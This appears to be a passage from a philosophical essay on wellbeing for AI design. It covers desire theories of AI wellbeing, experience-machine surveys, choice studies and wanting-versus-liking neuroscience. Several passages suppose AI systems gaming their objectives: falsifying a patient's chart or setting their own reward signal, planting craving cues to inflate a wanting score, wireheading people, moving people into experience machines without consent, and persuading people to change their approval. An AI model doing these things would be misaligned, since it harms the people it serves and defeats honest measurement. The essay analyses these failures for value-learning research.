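On some theories of wellbeing, things could go well for an AI without pleasure. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that desire theories may already apply to language agents, which combine a language model with stored memories, desires and plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, one such agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. On many accounts of desire, an agent wants something if it is disposed to act in ways that it believes would bring it about. If that is right, the agent wanted a party, and on a desire theory a successful party was good for it even if it felt nothing.

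A desire theory would count the hospital AI as well off while the patient stays ill, if the AI is a reward maximiser that wants only a high signal and can set the signal itself. A world-directed agent that wants her to recover, and has only a falsified chart to go on, would be worse off without knowing it, like Parfit's exile. On this theory, what is good for an AI depends on the goals its designers gave it, so they can't choose those goals by asking what would be good for the AI.

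The main objection is that nothing can be good or bad for a being without conscious experience. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most philosophers of wellbeing already accept that some goods don't depend on how anything feels, and the experience machine thought experiment is meant to show that such goods exist. If a fulfilled desire can benefit someone without changing her experience, they see no reason why it couldn't benefit a being that has no experience.

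They also imagine a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. Suppose it acquires a single permanent experience of a plain white field. It seems absurd that this experience would make its achievements good for it, so they conclude that consciousness isn't a separate requirement for wellbeing.

The white field example shows that an irrelevant experience makes no difference, but a defender of the objection can agree and still insist that a relevant experience is needed. Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from finding it genuinely appealing, and thinks that only the second kind of desire contributes to wellbeing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an AI might meet this condition if its desire comes from reasoning towards its basic goals, instead of from habit or compulsion. Someone who thinks that appeal has to be felt will reply that this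 describes only a well-organised disposition. The Smallville agent organised a party, but it is hard to establish whether it found the idea appealing, because its behaviour would look the same either way. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't claim to have proved their case, but they think it is probable enough that it would be wrong to make an AI worse off without some benefit to outweigh the harm.

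## Surveys and choice studies: what people choose when happiness and other aims conflict

The Smallville agent's behaviour doesn't show whether its party appealed to it, but people can at least answer questions about what appeals to them. Since about 2010, philosophers and economists have asked thousands of people to choose between happiness and something else. The philosophers mostly ask about the experience machine, while the economists ask about smaller, more familiar conflicts involving jobs, health and family.

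### Why most people refuse

Nozick expected his readers to stay out of the experience machine, and most do. For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers surveyed students in four first-year university classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 scenario, 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality.

Weijers also asked for reasons, and many respondents did not accept the scenario as described. Of those who refused, about 34 per cent rejected something they were told to assume, for instance by worrying that the machine would go wrong. Another 10 per cent added something to the scenario by calling the machine scary or unnatural. About 9 per cent disliked the idea of coming out every two years, which has nothing to do with the value of reality. Lorenzo Buscicchi, who reviews these studies for the Internet Encyclopedia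 of Philosophy, thinks it unfair to dismiss "unnatural" as a mistake, since the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's reasons for refusing.

Excluding all these answers, and assuming no student belongs to two of the groups, leaves about 31 refusals against 13 acceptances, so 70 per cent still choose reality. The bad reasons that students wrote down therefore can't explain most of the result, though a bias they were unaware of might.

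### Already inside

In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard looked for such a bias by asking readers to imagine that they were already living in a simulation. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to the door and explains that there has been a mix-up and the reader's whole life so far has been a computer program. The reader can go back to real life, or stay connected and forget the conversation.

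De Brigard put three versions of the scenario to 72 American undergraduates, 24 for each, and asked whether they would stay in the machine. Of those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay, compared with 46 per cent of those told nothing about real life and 50 per cent of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. In a further version, he told participants that life outside was not at all like the life they had known, and 59 per cent chose to stay.

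De Brigard attributed these answers to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. On this account, people refuse Nozick's machine because they would have to give up the life they have, and the same bias would keep them in the machine if they thought they had always lived there. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds risk aversion as another influence.

Status quo bias can't fully explain these choices, because going to prison and going to Monaco both mean leaving the only life one has known, yet 87 per cent avoided prison and only 50 per cent avoided Monaco. The reversed question is still subject to the bias, which now favours the machine because the machine is the status quo.

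We can roughly estimate the size of the status quo bias by assuming that it adds the same number of percentage points to whichever option is the status quo, and that the two groups of students were otherwise alike. Weijers found that 84 per cent chose reality when reality was the status quo, and De Brigard found that 54 per cent did when the machine was. Without the bias, the figure would be halfway between them, at 69 per cent, so the bias would be worth 15 points. The estimate is shaky, because Nozick's machine offers wonderful experiences, while De Brigard's neutral version leaves open which life is better. But it shows that a clear majority could still choose reality without the bias, even if the bias is large enough to move the answers from 84 to 54 per cent.

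Basil Smith, in *Can We Test the Experience Machine?* (2011), doubted that the pattern was a bias. Anyone who unplugs in De Brigard's story loses everyone they have ever known, and it isn't irrational to want to keep one's friends. Smith gave a similar scenario to a more varied group of people from two countries, stressing that they would have to start life over, and 71 per cent chose to stay in the machine.

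### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers tried to build a scenario in which neither option was the status quo. A stranger called Boris learns that he has been switching between reality and an experience machine without noticing, and has spent half his life in each. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and he will forget having chosen. Weijers told respondents to ignore the effects on Boris's family and on society, to assume that the machines always work, and to say what would be best for Boris himself.

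Of 77 students, about 55 per cent chose the machine, against 16 per cent for Nozick's version. By testing intermediate scenarios Weijers could divide up the rise of roughly 40 points, and Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, gives the breakdown:

| Change to the scenario | Rise in the share choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| Fewer irrelevant worries, still choosing for oneself | 16 points |
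| Choosing for a stranger | 12 points |
| A stranger who has already spent half his life in the machine | 12 points |

Only the last step isolates the effect of the status quo, and its 12 points are close to the 15 in the rough calculation above. The middle step is harder to interpret. Weijers suggests that people think more clearly about a stranger because they are less involved, but they might also just care less whether a stranger's life is real. The parents in Nozick's example, who wouldn't wish a happy but deceived life on their children, are closely involved, and it isn't obvious that this makes their judgement worse.

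Weijers concluded that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only mental states matter to wellbeing. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, explains why an even split is uninformative. Boris's life in the machine is far more enjoyable than his real one, so a respondent could think that reality is good in itself and still tell him to plug in because the extra pleasure outweighs it. The respondents who chose the machine may therefore include many people who aren't hedonists.

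In Rowland's version, Boris knows he will be equally happy whether he chooses the machine or the real life. Of 81 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, 73 said he should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The survey didn't offer the answer "it makes no difference", which is what a convinced hedonist should choose. Buscicchi considers this a serious flaw, and points out another problem that adding the option wouldn't fix. If Boris loses no pleasure by choosing reality, anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose it. Someone 99 per cent sure that only pleasure counts still has a slight reason to take the real life, and no reason to take the other. So the 90 per cent who chose reality may each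 care very little about it.

In their written explanations, only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference, and most described reality as mattering in itself. Taken with Weijers's result, this suggests that many people hold a view between Nozick's and the hedonist's, in which reality matters but enough extra pleasure can outweigh it. Yudkowsky's claim that happiness isn't the only thing that matters fits these answers well, though his refusal to take the pill however much fun it offers fits less well.

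### Pills and missing families

In *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study* (2018), Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested whether the machinery puts people off. They found that 29 per cent of respondents accepted a short version of Nozick's machine, compared with 53 per cent when the offer was a pill instead.

The pill removes the tanks and electrodes, but it also changes what people give up, so the 24 points may not just reflect dislike of the equipment. Someone who takes the pill still sees the real world and deals with real people, and only the feelings are artificial. Buscicchi therefore treats it as a different thought experiment, which sets pleasure against having feelings that suit the situation. Stock's pill is somewhere between the machine and the first pill. Like the machine, it gives the joy of a discovery that nobody has made, but it doesn't change the rest of the person's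 life.

Weijers later turned to Smith's point about relationships. He asked 140 American Mechanical Turk workers about a permanent place in a machine that serves one person. Life inside would be vastly more enjoyable, free of illness, and full of improved copies of the people they liked. Of these workers, 42 per cent thought it best for themselves to accept, compared with 16 per cent of the students who had read Nozick's original scenario. He then asked another 101 people to suppose that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines, so they would never meet again whether or not they accepted. In this group, 68 per cent thought it best for themselves to accept.

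In *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), Weijers infers that people care less about reality than about keeping up their relationships, even if only in experience. But the new detail takes away the real relationships that a person would keep by staying out, and it also makes staying out lonely, which a hedonist would count as a reason to plug in too. We can't tell from the extra 26 points which of these changes moved people. The remaining 32 per cent are perhaps more interesting, since they preferred a world without anyone they loved to a far more pleasant one with copies of them.

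People's willingness to accept also seems to depend on how their lives are going. In the first of these surveys, people were more likely to accept if they reported feeling depressed more often or being more interested in virtual reality. Weijers called this part of the work fishing, because he had tried many possible predictors without correcting for how many he tried.

K. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal Pure Pleasure Machine*, asked about something close to hedonium, a world where every sentient being is attached to a machine that gives a constant heroin-like high but no virtual world. Only 5.3 per cent of respondents at a Chinese university agreed that this was a good future that we should want to bring about. That is the strongest rejection in any of these surveys, and the question is closer than the others to the one facing an AI's designers. But it is also a question about what everyone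 should do, so moral views may have influenced the answers. Respondents may also have pictured the high as boring or squalid, though by stipulation it is neither.

The results so far are hard to compare without seeing the wording beside them:

| Study | Respondents | Choice | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | 24 students | Stay in the machine, or leave for prison | 87% |
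| De Brigard | 24 students | Stay, or leave for wealth in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | 79 students | Enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Weijers | 77 students | Machine for Boris, with far more pleasure | 55% |
| Rowland | 81 online workers | Machine for Boris, with equal happiness | 10% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Survey respondents | Enter the machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Survey respondents | Take the pill | 53% |
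| Weijers | 140 online workers | Permanent place in a personal machine | 42% |
| Weijers | 101 online workers | The same, with family already in machines | 68% |

### Do philosophers answer better?

David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers Survey collected the views of 1,785 academic philosophers on a hundred topics. About 77 per cent said they would not enter the experience machine, and 13 per cent said they would. On theories of wellbeing, a little over half accepted or leaned towards an objective list, and about a fifth towards desire satisfaction. Roughly one in ten favoured hedonism or another view on which only experience counts.

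These figures show that hedonism is a minority view in the profession. They would be evidence that it is false if philosophers were better than other people at judging such cases. Guido Löhr tested this in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* by giving several versions of the scenario to philosophers and to people without philosophical training. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions than everyone else. Some people refused the machine for themselves but would still advise a stranger to enter it for good.

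Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others had misimagined the case in some way. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son," although the scenario asks readers to set such duties aside. Buscicchi adds that philosophers may have a bias of their own, because for decades their textbooks presented the experience machine as a refutation of hedonism.

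A designer can't treat the 77 per cent as an expert measurement, but Löhr's findings don't show that the philosophers are wrong. Many of these philosophers hold an objective list theory because of arguments about knowledge, friendship or deceived businessmen, and would still hold it if nobody had thought of the experience machine.

### Sleep, salary and family

Economists have studied this through choices that people could really face. For *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones questioned about 2,700 Americans drawn from a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a national telephone survey and the student body at Cornell University.

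One scenario offered two jobs. The first paid $80,000 a year and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night. The second paid $140,000 but had unusual hours that allowed only about six hours of sleep. The researchers asked respondents which job they would choose and which would make them happier. Comparing the two answers shows how often people would knowingly choose the option they thought would make them less happy.

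People's choices matched their predictions of what would make them happier about 83 per cent of the time. Predicted happiness was the best single predictor of choice, which fits hedonism. Some of the mismatches were surely due to carelessness, but careless answers should fall roughly evenly on both sides, and these didn't. In the choice between jobs, people were more likely to favour the better-paid one when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

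Benjamin and colleagues then examined what else influenced the choices. At a given level of predicted happiness, people were more likely to choose an option if they expected it to give them more sense of purpose, more control over their lives, higher social status or a happier family. These results count against hedonism to different degrees. If a woman takes a job that will make her less happy so that her family will be happier, she isn't pursuing only her own pleasure, but pleasure may still be all she is trying to produce. An AI told to maximise everyone's pleasure could approve of her choice. It would have more trouble explaining why she would give up happiness for control over her own life.

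Benjamin, Heffetz and Kimball, with Nichole Szembrot, took the method much further in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014). They compiled a list of 136 aspects of wellbeing from the writings of philosophers, psychologists and economists. About 4,600 Americans chose between pairs of options that offered slightly more of some aspects and slightly less of others. The researchers used these choices to estimate a relative weight for each aspect.

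Respondents gave high weight to happiness and life satisfaction, and also to family, health, security, freedom and living by one's own values. Nozick had wondered how anyone could put percentages on what matters, and this study is a serious attempt to do so. But these aspects overlap considerably, because health and security make people happier. Respondents who valued security only as a means to happiness would also have given it weight, unless they kept the two strictly apart when answering.

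Matthew Adler, Paul Dolan and Georgios Kavetsos (2017) reported the result most favourable to happiness, in *Would You Choose to Be Happy?* They asked nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to compare whole lives. One life was high in happiness and low in something else, such as income, education, career success, family or physical health, and the other was the reverse. People generally chose the happier life. Health was the main exception, and many preferred to be healthy and less happy.

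Most people seem willing to give up career success for happiness but, in the experience machine surveys, unwilling to give up reality for it. Both can be true of the same person because the offers are very different. The happy person with a poor career still has some career, along with real friends and a working knowledge of the world. The person in Nozick's tank has no real accomplishments after entering it. Someone who values both happiness and achievement could sensibly trade away some achievement but not all of it. The career study also covered several types of happiness, and being satisfied with one's life isn't the same as feeling good.

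### Bad forecasts and imaginary offers

Hedonists can reply to all of this that people are poor judges of what they will enjoy, and there is good evidence for that. Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert (2003), in *Location, Location, Location*, studied students whose college assigned them to houses at random. The students expected their house to make a large difference to their happiness, but it made very little. The problem is likely to be worse for things that nobody has tried. *Preference Discovery* models people as learning their own tastes only by consuming things, and so choosing poorly until they have, and an online experiment supported its predictions. No one has tried an experience machine. Weijers told his respondents that they had once tried one and loved it, but they had only read about the experience.

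The reply that people misjudge what they would enjoy works well against some of the evidence. A person who refuses Nozick's machine, for example, may not have grasped how good it would feel. But the reply does not explain the people in the 2012 study who chose the option they expected to make them less happy. A man who thinks the sleep would make him happier but takes the money has chosen against his own forecast, even if that forecast is wrong. To explain his choice, a hedonist has to appeal to something other than a mistake about what he would enjoy. He may have been careless or weak-willed, or he may have been following a habit of earning that usually leads to happiness.

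A separate worry is that an imaginary choice has no consequences. People who say they would choose reality might act differently if someone really offered them bliss, and Smith argued that respondents can't put themselves in the position of a person facing so large a decision. Buscicchi thinks this distance could be an advantage, since a calm respondent may judge better than a frightened one. That is a fair answer if the question is what is good for people, but it doesn't address what they would do.

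For small and familiar choices, hypothetical answers can be quite reliable. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) compared real and imaginary payments in experiments with students in Seville and people in Kano province in Nigeria. Participants chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, and it made no difference whether the money was real. It would be rash to extend this finding to the experience machine, because people are familiar with money and waiting but not with such a machine.

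Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones found a better test in a real decision with large consequences. American medical students rank the hospitals where they would like to train, and a national matching system uses the rankings to assign them. In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), the researchers surveyed 561 students shortly after they had submitted their rankings. They asked how happy and how satisfied with life each student expected to be at each hospital, and about other features of each hospital, such as its prestige. The trade-offs implied by the rankings differed substantially from those implied by expected happiness. Expected life satisfaction matched the choices more closely than expected happiness did. The gap between what people choose and what they think will feel best therefore appears in real decisions as well as hypothetical ones.

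Real choices are also imperfect evidence of what people want, because they depend on what people are able to do. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford tells of an economist whose friend admires a sports car in a showroom and says he would like one. The economist replies that the friend can't want one, or he would have bought it, but the friend simply can't afford it. An AI that inferred people's aims from their behaviour alone would make the same mistake, concluding that people don't want the things they are too poor to buy.

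### From what people choose to what is good

The fact that most people value reality as well as pleasure doesn't prove that reality is good in itself, as Silverstein's smokers illustrate. Buscicchi thinks the argument for reality's value is better put as an inference to the best explanation, in which reality matters to so many people because it is valuable. The surveys weaken that inference by showing that people refuse the machine partly because they are attached to the life they have, distrust the machine and are concerned for relatives. They don't refute it, because they haven't shown that these motives fully explain people's choices, and in Rowland's survey and the two studies of choice and predicted happiness they apparently don't.

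For an AI meant to serve people's preferences, the evidence is much more direct. If it assumed that people wanted only to feel good, it would be wrong about most of them. It would also be wrong to assume that everyone would refuse the experience machine, since the share who accepted it for themselves ranged from 13 per cent of the philosophers to 68 per cent of the online workers in the scenario where their families had already gone in.

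The weights in the 2014 study of 136 aspects describe small changes to ordinary American lives, but a powerful optimiser would be choosing among extremes. Suppose the machine with 100 units to divide between pleasure and achievement splits them evenly. On all three accounts of total value, a little more pleasure is then worth exactly as much as a little more achievement, so a survey of people living at that point would produce equal weights whichever account was true. But a future of pure pleasure would keep none of the possible value on one account, most of it on another and all of it on the third. A designer therefore can't use a survey about small changes to find out which account is true.

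If status quo bias tends to make people endorse the life they already have, an AI that moved them into an experience machine without asking could expect about half of them to say afterwards that they would rather stay, and more if life outside had become unpleasant. Their approval would be sincere, but it would be poor evidence that they had wanted to go in.

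## Brain research on wanting and liking

Surveys record what people say they want, and people can be wrong about that. In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser argued that brain research had settled whether people want only pleasure. He began with a version of the experience machine that gives its user nothing but intense pleasure and flies them into deep space, where nobody can ever interfere. He said most people turn it down because they also want other things, such as visiting Costa Rica or seeing the people they love succeed. Because such intuitions can mislead, he then cited experiments that separate wanting (being driven towards something) from liking (finding it pleasant). He concluded that people desire more than pleasure, and that programming an AI to maximise pleasure therefore can't solve the problem of friendly AI. The experiments support his claim about desire much better than his claim about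 AI.

### Reading pleasure from a face

Much of this research goes back to Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan. Rats can't say whether they enjoy their food, so he studied their facial reactions. Terry Robinson and Berridge explain the method in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). Sweet tastes make human infants lick their lips and bitter ones make them gape, and apes, monkeys and rats react in similar ways. Researchers infuse a solution into the animal's mouth and count these reactions.

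In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) that he believed it too, until his own results changed his mind. Drugs that block dopamine did not weaken rats' reactions to sweetness. He and his colleagues then destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two of the brain's main reward areas. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own, but they licked their lips as much as normal rats did when sugar solution reached their mouths.

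Peciña, Cagniard and colleagues (2003), in *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*, tested the reverse, using mice with a mutation that gave them 70 per cent more dopamine in the gaps between brain cells. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, the mutants left the start box sooner than ordinary mice, paused less, ignored distractions better and took a more direct route. The mutants' facial reactions to sugar showed no more liking than those of ordinary mice.

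People with Parkinson's disease lose dopamine cells, and they can report what they feel. Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which patients gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes, even when they were apathetic about such rewards. Some Parkinson's drugs stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45 per cent of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, which sometimes grow into compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating or pursuit of sex. Some patients crave far more than their prescribed dose of L-Dopa, another Parkinson's medicine, and visit several neurologists to get it, but they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do.

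Liking seems to depend on much less of the brain than wanting does. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) attributes wanting to a large, distributed system and liking to a smaller set of "hedonic hotspots", where the right chemical, often an opioid, strengthens an animal's reactions to a pleasant taste. *'Liking' and 'wanting' food rewards* (Berridge, 2009) describes hotspots of about a cubic millimetre in two structures deep in the brain, the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum. Stimulating a hotspot often increases wanting as well, so the two systems are not fully independent, though they can be separated.

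For a hedonist, the weak point in the animal studies is that they infer pleasure from facial expressions. *The Neuroscience of Pleasure*, a companion piece by Muehlhauser, notes that infants born without most of their brains make the same expressions, as do animals that have had most of their brains surgically removed. This is why Berridge puts "liking" in quotation marks when he means the measurable reaction and not the conscious feeling. A hedonist cares only about the feeling, and lip-licking is a proxy for it, as smiles were in Hibbard's first scheme. The Parkinson's patients are better evidence on this point than the rat studies because they could describe their experience.

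### Wanting what was never pleasant

A salt experiment seems to help Muehlhauser's case most. He cited an early version that recorded rats' brain activity. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge later ran a version that tested behaviour, reported in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). They taught 12 rats that whenever one metal lever slid into the cage, a jet of water three times as salty as the sea would be squirted into their mouths. A second lever predicted sugar, and a third predicted nothing. The rats soon turned away at the sight of the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

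One night the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, which the rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the salt lever without delivering any salt. The rats rushed over to sniff and nibble it the first time it appeared. Their behaviour towards the lever that predicted nothing didn't change. Several days later, when their salt levels were normal again, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever.

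Berridge explains the switch with a formula from Zhang and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. In simplified form, leaving out any later rewards that the cue also predicts, it is:

wanting = *r* + log *κ*

Here *r* is the value the animal has learned to attach to the cue, and *κ* is the current state of its body and brain. Suppose, for illustration, that the salt lever has a learned value of −2. In the normal state *κ* is 1, its logarithm is 0, and wanting stays at −2. If salt hunger raises *κ* to 100, the natural logarithm is about 4.6 and wanting rises to +2.6, although the rat has learned nothing new. If cravings came only from remembered rewards, the rat would keep avoiding the lever until it had tasted salt again and found it good.

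This counts against Silverstein's explanation of why people value things besides happiness, which is that they come to want whatever has made them happy. Salt had never made these rats happy, but it was about to. Over 80 per cent of them made liking expressions towards the end of the lever's appearances, and when the salt arrived, they made about 40 times as many as on any earlier day. The rats wanted something they would now enjoy, so a hedonist can regard their desire as working perfectly.

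An experiment that Robinson and Berridge call "wanting what hurts" separates wanting from liking more cleanly. Researchers used light to stimulate part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, whenever a rat encountered a rod that gave mildly painful shocks. Ordinary rats avoid such a rod after one or two touches, but these rats hovered over it, touched it repeatedly, and climbed a barrier to reach it. They showed no sign of enjoying the shocks.

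Human examples of wanting without liking are usually less dramatic. In *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished draft, the philosopher Peter Carruthers describes taking a break from writing to play solitaire. He decides that the next game will be his last, but when it ends he finds himself dealing another, even though he is bored with the game and not at all reluctant to work. He stresses that he doesn't expect to enjoy it.

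### Was the electrode pleasant?

Since Robin Lee Powell put the case to Hibbard, the standard picture of a hedonistic AI has been one that puts electrodes in pleasure centres. The idea comes from an accidental discovery by James Olds and Peter Milner. They put an electrode into a rat's brain, missed the region they were aiming at, and noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the current. They then taught it to press a lever for more, and it pressed tirelessly. Their 1954 report, *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, has a neutral title, but Olds (1956) called a magazine article *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*.

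The psychiatrist Robert Heath later gave human patients buttons to stimulate their own brains. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* describes one of them, patient B-19, a 24-year-old whom Heath was trying to cure of depression and of his attraction to men. B-19 stimulated himself about 1,500 times in three hours and protested when the session ended. Heath reported that the current gave B-19 "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth".

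Later readers of such cases have doubted that the stimulation was pleasant. According to Carruthers, reviews of the human work found that patients showed little sign of enjoyment and mostly felt a bare urge to press the button again. Muehlhauser adds that some felt an unpleasant nervousness, but that in a few cases the stimulation does seem to have been pleasant. Judging by Heath's description, B-19 may be another of these exceptions. The number of presses can't show whether a patient felt pleasure, because a person would press just as often out of a strong craving as for a strong pleasure.

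So an AI that put electrodes wherever people pressed most would probably fill the world with craving. As in the example of the molecular smiley faces, its designers would have defined pleasure wrongly. An AI that understood hotspots could avoid this mistake. In *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, Murata and Berridge (2026) mapped another hotspot in a part of the brain that receives signals about smell. Better maps would make it easier to produce a future of real and uninterrupted pleasure, but they wouldn't settle whether that future would be good.

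### Revisions and rivals

Reviews from 2026, such as *Neural mechanisms of food preference and reward processing* and *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, still distinguish wanting from liking. The claim that dopamine is involved only in wanting now looks less clear-cut than it did in 2011. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reported that when rats tasted salt in their normal state, their dopamine cells fell below resting activity, but when they needed sodium, the same taste made the cells fire strongly. *Hedonic eating is controlled by dopamine neurons that oppose GLP-1R satiety* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) concluded that dopamine neurons control eating for taste as opposed to need. Dopamine is therefore active while an animal consumes a reward as well as while it seeks one. These findings don't revive the old theory, because something that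 keeps an animal eating need not make the food taste better, and the rats with almost no dopamine still licked their lips.

According to *Putting desire on a budget* (2012), changes in dopamine don't alter which food an animal prefers when food is freely available, but they do make a difference when the animal has to work for it. If so, Peciña's mutant mice may just have minded the running less than other mice did, rather than valuing sugar more.

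Edmund Rolls, in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), calls the separation of wanting and liking "apparent". He argues that genes specify certain things as rewards, and that the same specification makes an animal work for a reward and produces the emotion when the reward arrives. In his view, this is more efficient than specifying each separately. Rolls accepts that cues can trigger approach through a process that dopamine controls, and that this contributes to addiction. If he is right, people and other animals normally want the same things they like, and the exceptions are by-products of learning about cues.

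New human studies fit Berridge's account without proving it. *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression* (2026) compared how people with and without major depression rated their wanting and liking of various foods. At the first stage, when they saw only pictures, the depressed participants reported less wanting than the others but no less liking. *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals* (2026) reports a brain-imaging experiment in which the nucleus accumbens responded most clearly to the cue, while a region at the front of the brain responded most to the arrival of juice. The researchers call the wanting-and-liking interpretation inferential because they did not ask participants how much they enjoyed the juice.

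### From an urge to a value

Muehlhauser was right that not all motivation aims at pleasure. The shock-rod rats, the Parkinson's patients and the solitaire player are all hard to explain otherwise. But his conclusion about AI works only against someone who argues that people desire only pleasure, that an AI should maximise whatever people desire, and so that it should maximise pleasure. One reader asked him at the time who argued this way. Hedonists like Toby don't, since their view is about what is good for people, not what people desire.

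The wanting in these experiments also differs from the desires people mention when they turn down the pleasure machine. Berridge's "wanting" is an urge triggered by a cue, and it need not be conscious. In one study that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose and another for salt water. They said that both were worthless and insisted that they had sampled them equally, but the records showed that they kept choosing the cocaine. Someone who hopes that her sister's business succeeds has a different kind of desire, which she can state, defend and give up for a reason. The finding that dopamine can produce urges without pleasure is only weak evidence that she is hoping for something other than pleasure. The surveys of jobs and hospitals, despite their faults, address that question more directly.

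Hedonists can argue that when wanting no longer matches liking, people call it an illness. Addiction fits this description in Robinson and Berridge's theory, which holds that repeated doses make a vulnerable person's dopamine system permanently more reactive to drug cues, so wanting grows even though liking doesn't. If the clearest examples of desire without pleasure are compulsions, perhaps pleasure is the standard for telling healthy desires from unhealthy ones.

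Addiction doesn't fit that last step well, though. In a ten-year study of drinkers that Robinson and Berridge cite, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it "remained high and stable". So their problem can't have been that they stopped enjoying alcohol. A hedonist will point to the other pleasures they lost through drinking, while a critic will point to ruined work, neglected children and the loss of control over their own lives, and brain scans don't support one explanation over the other. Addiction also doesn't show that every desire without pleasure is a malfunction. Freud refused painkillers so that he could think, and nobody takes that as a sign that his dopamine system had broken down.

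### Three ways to read a smoker

The research has a more practical use for designers whose AI learns people's values by observing them. IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, notes that many alignment methods use revealed preferences, which are inferred from people's choices, and that people's actions may not reflect their actual desires. Berridge and Aldridge similarly distinguish decision utility, how strongly someone is moved to choose a thing, from experienced utility, how much they enjoy it. Cravings triggered by cues raise decision utility without raising experienced utility.

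*Acknowledging Human Preference Types to Support Value Learning*, a forum post, proposes that designers collect separate data on liking, wanting and approval. They would measure liking from people's facial expressions and approval by asking people to rate each situation numerically. They would estimate wanting by inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a person's behaviour to infer what reward they seem to be pursuing.

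Take a smoker who craves cigarettes, no longer enjoys them and wishes he didn't smoke. The scores below are invented.

| Source of data | Score for smoking | What an AI might do if it used only this source |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting | +8 | Keep him supplied, and leave lighters where he will see them |
| Liking | −2 | Take the cigarettes away, or alter his brain so that they taste wonderful |
| Approval | −6 | Help him to stop, or talk him into approving |

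An AI that judged its success by how much people want things would be feeding a compulsion when it served an addicted person, and it might not be able to tell. Addicted people are often ingenious at finding money and a supplier, so they can seem to be intelligently pursuing something they value. Wanting also depends heavily on the setting. Robinson and Berridge report that flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving during a long flight but begin to feel it as landing approaches. An AI could therefore raise its score just by placing cues that trigger wanting. It could also make rewards unpredictable, since a cue that is followed by a reward half the time attracts rats more strongly than one that always is.

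People can also want something less than they would enjoy it. If the depression study is right, an AI that gave people what they sought would offer depressed patients less food than they would enjoy.

Using liking as the measure avoids these errors, but an AI that could act directly on hotspots could raise this score by wireheading people. Adding the three scores doesn't help much either. In this case they sum to zero, so the AI would be indifferent to whether he smokes. If the designers had measured wanting in units half the size, its score would be +16, the total would be +8, and the AI would fetch him a cigarette. The post proposes putting the three measures on a common scale first, but the choice of scale determines how much an urge counts against a considered judgement.

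For this smoker, liking and approval at least agree. They can conflict for a dying man of ninety who craves cigarettes, enjoys them enormously, and long ago promised his daughter he would never smoke again. She will not find out, and the harm to his lungs no longer matters, but he may still disapprove of lighting one. A hedonist should tell him to smoke, unless guilt would spoil the pleasure, while a success theorist would say that keeping his word is part of how he wanted his life to go.

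Approval can also be mistaken. Someone raised to be ashamed of a harmless pleasure may disapprove of it all his life, and his enjoyment is then some evidence that the disapproval is wrong. People also approve of things they misunderstand, and a persuasive machine could change their ratings. Armstrong studied the incentive for a machine to do this. Approval's advantage over wanting and liking is that people can consider both when deciding what they approve of. The smoker knows that he craves cigarettes and no longer enjoys them, and he can weigh both facts when he says that he would rather stop.

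## AI systems tuned to what users enjoy: experiments and deployed products

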